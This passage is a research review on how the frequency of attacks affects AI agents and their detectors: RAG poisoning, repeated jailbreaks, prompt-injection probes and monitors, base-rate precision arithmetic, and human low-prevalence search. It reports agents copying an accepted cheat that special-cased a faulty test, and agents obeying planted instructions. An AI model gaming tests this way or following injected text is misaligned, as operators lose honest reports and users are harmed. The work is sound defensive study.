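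Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. They varied the number of attacks, which were false passages written to produce a particular wrong answer. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard question set, Llama-3-8B's responses contained the attacker's answer for 17 questions with no false passages, 60 with one false passage per question and 96 with five.

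More false passages did more damage, but not necessarily by making the model less resistant. If each of five passages had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, slightly more than the 96% observed. In all 96 cases, at least one of the injected passages was enough to produce the attacker's answer on its own. The false passages also displaced genuine ones, because the system retrieved only five passages per question.

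The effect on some automatic detectors was much larger. Two of them measure how unevenly the retrieved passages score for relevance to the question. With thresholds set to raise false alarms on 1% of clean questions, both caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one injected passage, but none of the 96 that used five. This is probably because a single false passage stands out from the genuine ones, while five resemble one another and leave nothing to contrast with them. An agent that judged emails by comparing them with the rest of the inbox could fail in the same way.

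But not every defence did worse when there were more injected passages. TrustRAG, a filter that removes suspicious passages and resolves conflicts with the model's own knowledge, made no difference to the count of target answers with one injected passage, which stayed at 60, but cut it from 96 to 32 with five. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, which counted some answers that mentioned the false claim in order to reject it. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, endorsement with TrustRAG was near 10% in both conditions. A prompt asking the model to be careful about unreliable evidence did far worse. It raised endorsement from 35% to 61% with one passage, and with five passages endorsement was about 93% among the answers that the judge could classify.

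### Agents that copy a cheat

The largest effect of context on current agents comes from a study with no outside attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Each team shared a file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

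Working alone, 7% of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat did so, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A dose experiment on three models found that the first cheat mattered most:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

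Luna's rate without any cheat in view is high here compared with the 4%, probably because of how the instructions were worded. Vaid found that one sentence saying code is accepted if it passes the visible tests was enough to make many agents with an empty record cheat.

This is imitation of peers rather than submission to an outside attack, since nobody wrote the cheat to turn the agents against their operator. The record also gave the agents a working method for passing a test that honest code could not pass, so some may have copied it because it was useful, not because it made cheating seem normal. The effect was not universal either, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

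Even so, the study shows that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly after one bad precedent, even though its weights and the explicit rule are unchanged. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

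### More attacks, more chances

Many attacks can also defeat an agent whose resistance never changes. If each of k independent attacks succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 2%, this gives 18% for ten attacks and 64% for fifty, even though the agent resists the fiftieth attack as well as the first. If seeing ten attacks made the agent more suspicious and lowered q to 1%, the chance of at least one success would still be 9.6%, nearly five times the risk from a single attack at the original rate. An agent can therefore be more vigilant in an inbox full of attacks and still be more likely to fall for at least one.

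Solving the formula for the success rate per attack can reveal a change in the model's resistance. Suppose an agent gives in to 2% of attacks that appear alone, and at least one attack succeeds in 40% of runs when the inbox contains ten similar attacks. Independent attacks would each need a success rate of about 5% to produce that figure, so resistance has probably weakened. If at least one attack succeeded in only 10% of runs, the implied rate would be about 1%, which would suggest that the agent had become more vigilant.

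That second inference is unsafe, because success rates also rise more slowly with repeated attempts when some targets are harder than others. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. But if each attempt had a 7.5% chance against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what the tests found, without any change in the model between attempts.

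*Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyses this effect for repeated jailbreak attempts on a set of harmful prompts. For a single prompt, the chance that the model has resisted every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula. Across a large and varied set, it falls more slowly, because the easy prompts soon succeed and the hard ones remain. Eventually the hardest prompt accounts for most of the remaining chance, and the decline becomes exponential again.

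In the pop-up study, GPT-4-Turbo under one defence clicked on only 10.4% of pop-ups but did so at least once in 44% of tasks. If clicks were independent at that rate, the chance of at least one would reach 44% after five or six pop-ups and 81% after fifteen, the maximum number of steps. A success rate per task can therefore make an agent look much weaker than a rate per attack, and comparing the two across studies doesn't show whether its vigilance changed. Scoring only a fixed target attack avoids this problem.

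### Attacks shown with compliance and with refusal

The evidence for growing suspicion and the evidence for weakening resistance conflict less than they seem to, because most experiments show attacks together with responses. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful mode, much as Wei and colleagues did for refusals. If the harmful mode starts with probability λ, and a fraction r of k examples is harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

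ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + k × [rα − (1 − r)β].

Here α is the weight of each compliant example, β is the weight of each safe one, and r, the "harmful" fraction, is the share of examples in which the assistant complied. More examples make the model less safe if r is above β/(α + β), and safer if r is below it. A context made up entirely of attacks could therefore still push the model towards safety if it showed the assistant handling them safely.

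One defence that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested comes close to doing this. They added five examples, each pairing an image optimised for attack with a benign answer, to contexts that already held harmful examples. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate of image attacks fell from 57.7% to 38.1%, even though the context contained more attack images. Examples that paired harmless images with refusals lowered it only to 43.0%. The benign answers also lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks, from 72.1 to 70.3.

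The formula is too simple in at least one respect, because it gives every compliant example the same weight. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds of success by 1.2, while the next eight together raised them by only 0.8. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues account for this by allowing the information in similar examples to overlap.

Vaid found that agents copied a cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but still far more often than they cheated alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one cheated. A record of misbehaviour that someone else caught still shows that a peer tried it and how. A log of successful attacks marked "blocked by filter" might therefore weaken an agent's resistance, even where a log of its own refusals would strengthen it.

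In a real inbox, the agent itself produces the responses that build up in its context, so obeying one planted instruction could make it more likely to obey the next, and ignoring the first few could make it more likely to ignore later ones. Successful attacks could then be concentrated in a few runs, even if every run used the same agent and inbox. Zhang, Yu and Yang saw agents get stuck repeatedly clicking on pop-ups, though some tasks may just have been easier to attack than others.

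If this is right, the direction of the effect depends on how well the agent already resists attacks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface without added safeguards. An agent that resists as consistently as Claude did in the coding environment would fill its context with examples of resistance, and imitating them should make the next attack harder. Weakening is more plausible if the agent already fails often or an attacker can forge the record of its earlier answers.

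## The case that the gap is the arithmetic of rare events

A larger share of a model's alarms can be false in use than in a test, even if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose it catches the same fraction of attacks in each setting and raises false alarms on the same fraction of harmless inputs. Most of its alarms can be correct in the test, where attacks are common, but false in use, because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks there.

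The problem is old in computer security, where intrusion detection systems watch computers and networks for signs of a break-in. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, credit the point to Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence while ignoring how common it is.

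### How precision depends on the attack rate

Let π be the fraction of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N inputs, πN are attacks, and the detector catches D × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it raises false alarms on F × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

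For a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a million inputs give these results:

| Attack rate | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |

The ratio of correct to false alarms is [π/(1 − π)] × (D/F), and D/F is 18 in every row. This gives 18 correct alarms for each false one when half the inputs are attacks, but only 18 for every 9,999 false ones when one input in 10,000 is an attack.

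Catching more attacks barely raises precision when attacks are this rare. Perfect detection would raise it only from 0.18% to 0.20% in the last row. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms that far, but the detector then misses most attacks. If the scores follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, this detector has a d' of about 2.9. Raising its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.01% would cut the detection rate to 21%, and only about 18% of the alarms would be correct at an attack rate of 0.01%. An operator who gets 50,000 false alarms per million emails might still raise the threshold, or might switch the detector off. Either decision would make detection lower in use than in the test, even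 though the model's response to each input hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic makes successful attacks rarer in use than in tests. If an agent obeys 10% of planted instructions, an attack succeeds in 5% of cases when half of them contain one, but in only one case in 100,000 when 0.01% do. A test with many attacks therefore overstates both how often the agent will be hijacked and how far its operator can trust an alarm.

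### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of a hijack in an agent's behaviour, mostly in the record of its tool calls. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work.

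Four of the eleven evaluations report a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the detection and false-alarm rates, so it does not change with the attack rate, and a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision when attacks are rare.

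Abbasi and colleagues demonstrated this on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. One of their detectors is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that uses counts of the tools called and features such as run length. It reached an AUROC of 0.879, equivalent to a d' of about 1.65 for bell curves of equal width. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and raised false alarms on 19% of harmless runs.

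About half of the test runs were attacks, so roughly 80% of the alarms were correct. At an attack rate of 2%, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only 7.6% of alarms correct, or about twelve false alarms for each correct one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated the low-rate figures from the formula rather than running the detector on a collection in which 2% of runs were attacks. The calculation is sound here because the detector scores each finished run separately, so the share of attacks among the other runs cannot affect its scores. It would be less reliable for an agent that reads fifty emails in one context, since the agent's detection and false-alarm rates might depend on how many of those emails are attacks.

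Precision also depends on which harmless cases a test includes. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure comes from the mix in the test, where 27% of harmless runs were hard negatives. Replacing every ordinary run with a hard negative lowers precision as much as reducing the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%.

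A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate the false-alarm rate in use. If its harmless cases are unusually difficult, the rate will be lower in use than in the test, which partly offsets the effect of rare attacks on precision. If they are too easy, the rate will be higher in use, and precision will be even worse than the attack rate alone would suggest.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released as part of its LlamaFirewall security software. The monitor gives a language model the user's request and a record of the agent's actions, then asks it to judge whether the latest step serves some aim other than the user's. It never reads the planted text. The researchers ran the monitor with two language models, both on AgentDrift and on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.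 The table compares the monitor with two of their own detectors, the logistic regression and a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls.

| Detector | Test data | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Sequence network | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
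| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions of the monitor have almost the same AUROC and detection rate, but one has more than three times the precision of the other because its false-alarm rate is lower. The 32% estimate is uncertain (95% interval: 20% to 59%) because the 3.8% false-alarm rate is based on only about fifteen false alarms in 392 harmless runs. The AgentDojo results may also overstate the monitor's performance, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

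One detector did keep its precision above 50% on AgentDrift at a 2% attack rate. It classified runs by the words in them and raised no false alarms. But the software that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each category of run, and the detector had learned to recognise the templates. On AgentDojo it did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52. High precision on a benchmark can thus reflect how the researchers made the data.

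### Precision at an assumed rate of 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same correction to a related task, in which a model predicts from the early steps of an agent's run whether the run will end in an unethical action. The benchmark calculates precision as if 8% of runs end badly. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the bad runs, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the bad runs. No model in the main results met the benchmark's fairly lenient standard of missing at most 25% of bad runs with a precision of at least 70%.

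The 8% is a rough stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by agents. It is the share of user requests that were malicious in two studies of real chatbot conversations. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges the mismatch and uses the figure as the closest available. Precision depends heavily on this rate. In the benchmark's example, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 44% at a base rate of 8%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 8%.

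A precision of 100% is also weak evidence that precision would stay high when attacks are rare. With no false alarms in the test, the formula gives 100% at any attack rate. A larger sample of harmless runs might have contained a few false alarms, and at a low attack rate a few would be enough to make most alarms wrong.

### Attack-heavy training and false alarms

The formula takes the false-alarm rate as given, but that rate depends partly on the share of attacks in the detector's training data. Suppose half the training examples are attacks, and the detector's scores are accurate probabilities for such data. An email with a score of 90% then has odds of 9 to 1 of being an attack. If only 2% of emails are attacks in deployment, the correct odds are 49 times lower, which is a probability of about 16%. A detector that still raises an alarm at any score above 50% will raise far too many false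 alarms, whatever its context contains.

Developers can correct for this by adjusting the scores or moving the threshold. It is harder to correct a detector that has learned to respond to superficial features of the attacks in its training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model to resist injections, by giving the models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama-3 with StruQ training refused the first question in 6% of cases and the second in 90%. Without the training, it refused the first in 0.5% of cases and the second in 4%. Injections often come late in a prompt, and the trained model had apparently learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack.

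When Li and colleagues put five harmless questions in one prompt, a Mistral model trained with StruQ rejected later questions more often than earlier ones. This finding complicates experiments that place a target attack after many other items, because a model might refuse the later item more often even if everything before it were harmless.

Suspicious words can have the same effect as position. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, rejected 9% of ordinary safe prompts and 59% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. For a filter from the company ProtectAI, the figures were 14% and 54%. When Li and colleagues removed the suspicious words, ProtectAI's rate dropped to 24%, but LakeraGuard's dropped only to 48%, so something else about those prompts must also have triggered it. By contrast, Mistral with SecAlign training refused none of the prompts with suspicious words. These results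 show that some defences rely on surface cues, but not that a high share of attacks in the training data causes this, because Li and colleagues did not vary that share.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on data in which 53% of the prompts were injections. The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. (F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and its maximum is 1.) The detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had taken from public collections for discussing subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts.

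If the detector caught 99% of attacks, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 62% with the first false-alarm rate and 6% with the second. Shire and Kim describe the 872 prompts as a stress test, so the false-alarm rate on real traffic should fall between the two unless nearly all of that traffic is about the subjects those prompts cover. A help desk for security software would have a rate closer to the second than a travel agent would.

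Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. Many of the false alarms had scores close to those of real attacks. Adding attack-like harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on other prompts written in the same style, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained.

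The clearest evidence that training data affects false alarms comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes on six open models in AgentDojo. The usual training data contains only attacked runs. Its harmless examples are the moments in those runs when the agent has not just read an injection, so they differ from the attacks in timing and in how much text the agent has just read, as well as in content.

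Kale and Vishwanath therefore added harmless examples that closely resembled the attacks but contained no injection. Some were "clean twins", the same moment of the same task without the planted text. Others were look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks without the formatting, so that formatting alone would not identify an attack. The table compares the same kind of classifier before and after the change, at its default threshold. The figures are medians across the six models, in applications included in the probes' training data.

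| Harmless case | Flagged after the usual training | Flagged after training with the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% |

As false alarms fell, the share of successful attacks that the probes caught rose from 91% to 95%, with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The probes also became better at telling attacks from their clean twins, with AUROC rising from 0.92 to 0.98.

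In applications that the probes had not seen, the improvement looks more like a higher threshold. False alarms on clean twins fell from 39% to 6%, but detection of attacks without special formatting also fell, from 89% to 58%, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92.

A lower share of attacks in the training data explains little of this. Kale and Vishwanath weighted attacks and harmless examples equally when they fitted the classifier, which removes the simple effect of the share on its scores. Adding clean twins to the usual data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. As a control, they instead added the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation, which cut those false alarms only to 45%. A developer would therefore gain much less from making attacks rarer in training with arbitrary harmless text than from adding harmless text that closely resembled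 the attacks.

Kale and Vishwanath calculated how many tool outputs a probe would flag for a slower second check, assuming that 1% of outputs were attacks. The standard probe, a slightly different classifier trained on the usual data, would flag 315,000 of every million outputs, compared with 74,000 for the probe trained with the added examples. Since only 10,000 of the million are attacks, at most about 3% of the standard probe's flags and 14% of the improved probe's would be correct. With a stricter threshold, each probe would flag about 20,000 outputs, but the standard probe then caught only 79% of successful attacks, compared with 95% for the improved probe.

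### False alarms in an email test

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers tuned each detection classifier to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless cases, which included 300 synthetic emails. When they later replayed the attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, two text classifiers detected 60% and 68% of those from the contest's first phase, and a language model acting as a judge detected 99.4%.

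Combining defences catches more attacks but can lower precision. Abdelnabi and colleagues detected 99.8% of the attacks by raising an alarm whenever a text classifier, a probe or the judge did. If each of the three had the maximum allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, and their false alarms were independent, the combination would flag about 14% of harmless emails. It would catch four more of every thousand attacks than the judge alone, but at a 1% attack rate its precision would be 7%, compared with the judge's 17%.

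In the replays, the organisers used stricter settings for the text classifiers and probes, and none of the defences raised a false alarm on the 300 harmless synthetic emails. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At an attack rate of 0.01%, that would make about 99 out of 100 alarms false. A sample of 300 is therefore far too small to establish whether an operator could rely on the alarms. Synthetic emails may also be easier to classify than real ones.

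### What the arithmetic cannot explain

If rarity were the whole explanation, changing the share of attacks in the context would change only precision and the total number of successful attacks, not the detection rate or the attack success rate. The arithmetic is therefore enough to explain the gap when a detector sees each case separately and the cases in testing are like those in use. It cannot explain changes in the model's own responses, such as Llama-3.1-8B refusing more harmless questions as Maskey and colleagues added harmful documents, or the attack success rate rising as Zhang, Mistry and colleagues added compliant examples.

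A difference between a benchmark and real use is harder to interpret. The attacks and the harmless emails usually differ as well as the attack rate, and their differences alone could change the detection or false-alarm rate.

Precision alone can also hide a change in the model. For example, the detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in a test full of attacks might flag inputs less readily in ordinary use, so that its false-alarm rate falls to 1%. With the same d', its detection rate would fall to 73%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 60%, instead of the 27% that the formula gives for the rates measured in the test. An operator who tracked only precision would see a better result than predicted, although the detector would be missing 27% of attacks instead of 10%.

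## Whether rarity moves the threshold or the ability to tell attacks apart

A model that reacts to the share of attacks in its context may have changed how readily it suspects a message (its threshold) or how well it tells attacks from harmless mail (its discrimination). An operator can correct the threshold by changing the instructions or the penalties for errors, but cannot restore lost discrimination that way.

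Suppose an agent catches 84% of attacks in a test and flags 16% of harmless emails, which gives a d' of 2. In ordinary use it catches only 50% of attacks. If only its threshold has risen, it now flags about 2% of harmless emails, and an instruction to be more careful can restore both the old detection rate and the old false alarm rate. If it still flags 16% of harmless emails, it has become worse at telling attacks from harmless emails. Its d' has fallen to 1, and it would have to flag half of all harmless emails to catch 84% of attacks again.

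The three views lead to different predictions. If attacks make a model suspicious, a context full of them should lower its threshold. If attacks weaken its resistance, its threshold may rise or it may become worse at telling attacks apart, though an agent can also recognise an attack and obey it anyway. If the gap is only arithmetic, neither the threshold nor the ability to tell attacks apart changes.

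### Rare targets in human search

Psychologists have studied this question in people for much longer. Targets appear on half the trials in a standard laboratory search task, whereas breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In 2005, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, drew attention to people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial baggage-screening task missed targets four times as often when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

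Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the session. A good study of agents would likewise keep the attacks the same and vary what surrounds them. But the session also differed from a working day in other ways, such as how closely people pay attention.

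*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search to separate changes in threshold from changes in the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Each comparison compared a condition with targets on 1–30% of trials, usually 2–5%, with one that had targets on 40–60%. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between conditions by the spread of individual scores.

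| Measure | Change when targets are rare (g) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.80 higher | 1.46 to 2.14 higher | 0.10 to 3.50 higher |
| Discrimination | 0.13 lower | 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher | 0.92 lower to 0.66 higher |

The threshold shift is very large, and the change in discrimination is not statistically significant. The g of 1.80 measures the shift relative to differences between people, so it does not translate to 1.8 standard deviations on the evidence scale in Landy's formula. The true shift may be smaller. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, and less precise studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks more likely explain that pattern.

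The shift grew by about 0.054 for each extra percentage point of difference in target frequency between the two conditions, so comparing 50% with 2% should give a shift about 1.2 larger than comparing 50% with 25%. People seem to respond to how rare the targets are, not just to whether they are rare.

Feedback after every trial increased the shift by a further 0.97 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "no target" was the right answer, which teaches people to expect none. Feedback at the end of each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn what they missed.

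Only some of the extra misses come from people looking at a target and rejecting it. In a leading account, searchers have a second threshold for when to give up and answer "no target". An agent could similarly miss attacks by opening only some of the emails or reading only the top of a file. Its detection rate would fall even if it judged everything it read the same way as before.

### How far people can undo the shift

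If rarity mainly moves a threshold, a task that needs no threshold should remove the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe such a task in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, and the effect disappeared. It returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

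Changing rewards or feedback can also counter the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, although prevalence still had the stronger influence. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the usual shift and made them too ready to report cancer.

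Most practical remedies have failed, however. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairs of searchers and enforced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but they also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Even if a shift in threshold is reversible in principle, it may be hard to reverse in people at work.

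The threshold may be easier to adjust in language models. The main result of Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals is that system prompts affect response bias more than discriminability. The warning that Robinson and colleagues gave their agents also had much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues tested a remedy that raises the share of targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared on 10% of 250 ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. For about half of the students, one block also mixed in 50 probe trials that all contained a T and ended with feedback. This raised the overall share of trials with a target to 25%. These students found more of the Ts on the ordinary trials than they did in a block without probes. For the other students, a single run of 50 extra trials, half of them with a T, worked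 about as well.

Later experiments used two targets, T and O, to test how far the benefit spread. Probes did not improve detection of a target that never appeared in them. In the last experiment, with 81 participants, one target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The hit rate for the common target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rarer one was not significant. Participants who received no feedback on the probes still became better at finding the common target, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more frequent.

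They also suggest that the probes improved discrimination, which would make this an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis. False alarms did not rise, but this is weak evidence of better discrimination because they were too rare to calculate d' or the threshold. If the false-alarm rate was 1% without probes, a threshold shift large enough to explain the average rise in hits, from 68.7% to 74.4%, would have raised that rate to only about 1.6%, or less than one extra false alarm per participant over 120 trials without a target.

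An eye-tracking experiment gives better support. Probes reduced the share of targets that participants missed without looking at them from 17.8% to 12.5%, but did not significantly change the share that they looked at but failed to recognise. On trials without a target, participants looked first at letters resembling the target that was common in the probes. They had apparently learned from the probes where to look, rather than becoming more willing to report a target.

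If language models behave similarly, an inbox full of attacks will improve detection only of attacks like those already in it. Under the Bayesian argument for suspicion, crude attacks should also make a model warier of a subtle one. A study whose target attack closely resembled the surrounding attacks could not distinguish these possibilities.

### When people widen a rare category

Rarity can also make people more inclined to see what they are looking for. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Participants who saw a stable mix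 did not change their judgements.

The effect still appeared when the researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer, when the drop was sudden, and when participants were told to answer consistently, with or without a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. In the statistical model, the effect was about 27% larger with the instruction alone than without it, and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus together. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

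Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when threatening faces became rare and when unethical research proposals did, a task closer to reading emails. People who saw fewer clearly unethical proposals began to reject ambiguous ones. The researchers did not calculate d' or a threshold, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. In their graphs, judgements of borderline items change while judgements of clear cases stay much the same, which is consistent with a lower threshold.

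An agent that behaved like this would be most suspicious of borderline emails when attacks are rare. A test full of attacks would then understate its vigilance in ordinary use, which is the opposite of what the suspicion view predicts.

Feedback goes a long way towards explaining why rarity has opposite effects in different experiments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared judgements with and without it. As Caruso and colleagues describe the results, people who received no feedback widened the rare category, while people who did receive it narrowed the category. Later studies of more realistic tasks give a less tidy picture:

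| Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Placing single items on a continuum, such as coloured dots | People widen the rare category | People narrow it |
| Judging skin lesions | Weak widening | People are more reluctant to report a target |
| Spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells | No reliable shift | People miss more of the rare targets |
| Visual search in the pooled studies | Smaller rise in threshold | Larger rise in threshold |

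The range of items also affects how much people widen a category when examples of it become rare. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later study by Levari in which examples of the rare category covered a wider range, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. The widening shrank or disappeared. This suggests that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have recently seen, and a purplish dot ranks among the bluest when there are few blue dots.

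An agent reading an inbox is more like Levari and colleagues' participants than like a student who gets feedback on every trial, because emails can be ambiguous and usually nobody tells the agent whether it judged them correctly. But training on labelled attacks does correct the model's mistakes, which makes training more like the experiments with feedback. The human evidence therefore does not predict which way a model's threshold will move when attacks become rare in its context.

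### Harmful sentences in long prompts

For language models, the most relevant experiment is by Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained numbered sentences drawn at random from one of three public collections, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful sentences.

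Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each prompt. The prompts were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences at about 30 tokens per sentence. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated each setting 128 times with new random samples. The results were similar when they extended the prompts to 30,000 tokens for Qwen and Mistral.

Recall (the detection rate) and precision both rose as the harmful share rose. The share of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the share that was harmful. When the same models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. Llama-3, for instance, flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech collection, although 38% were harmful.

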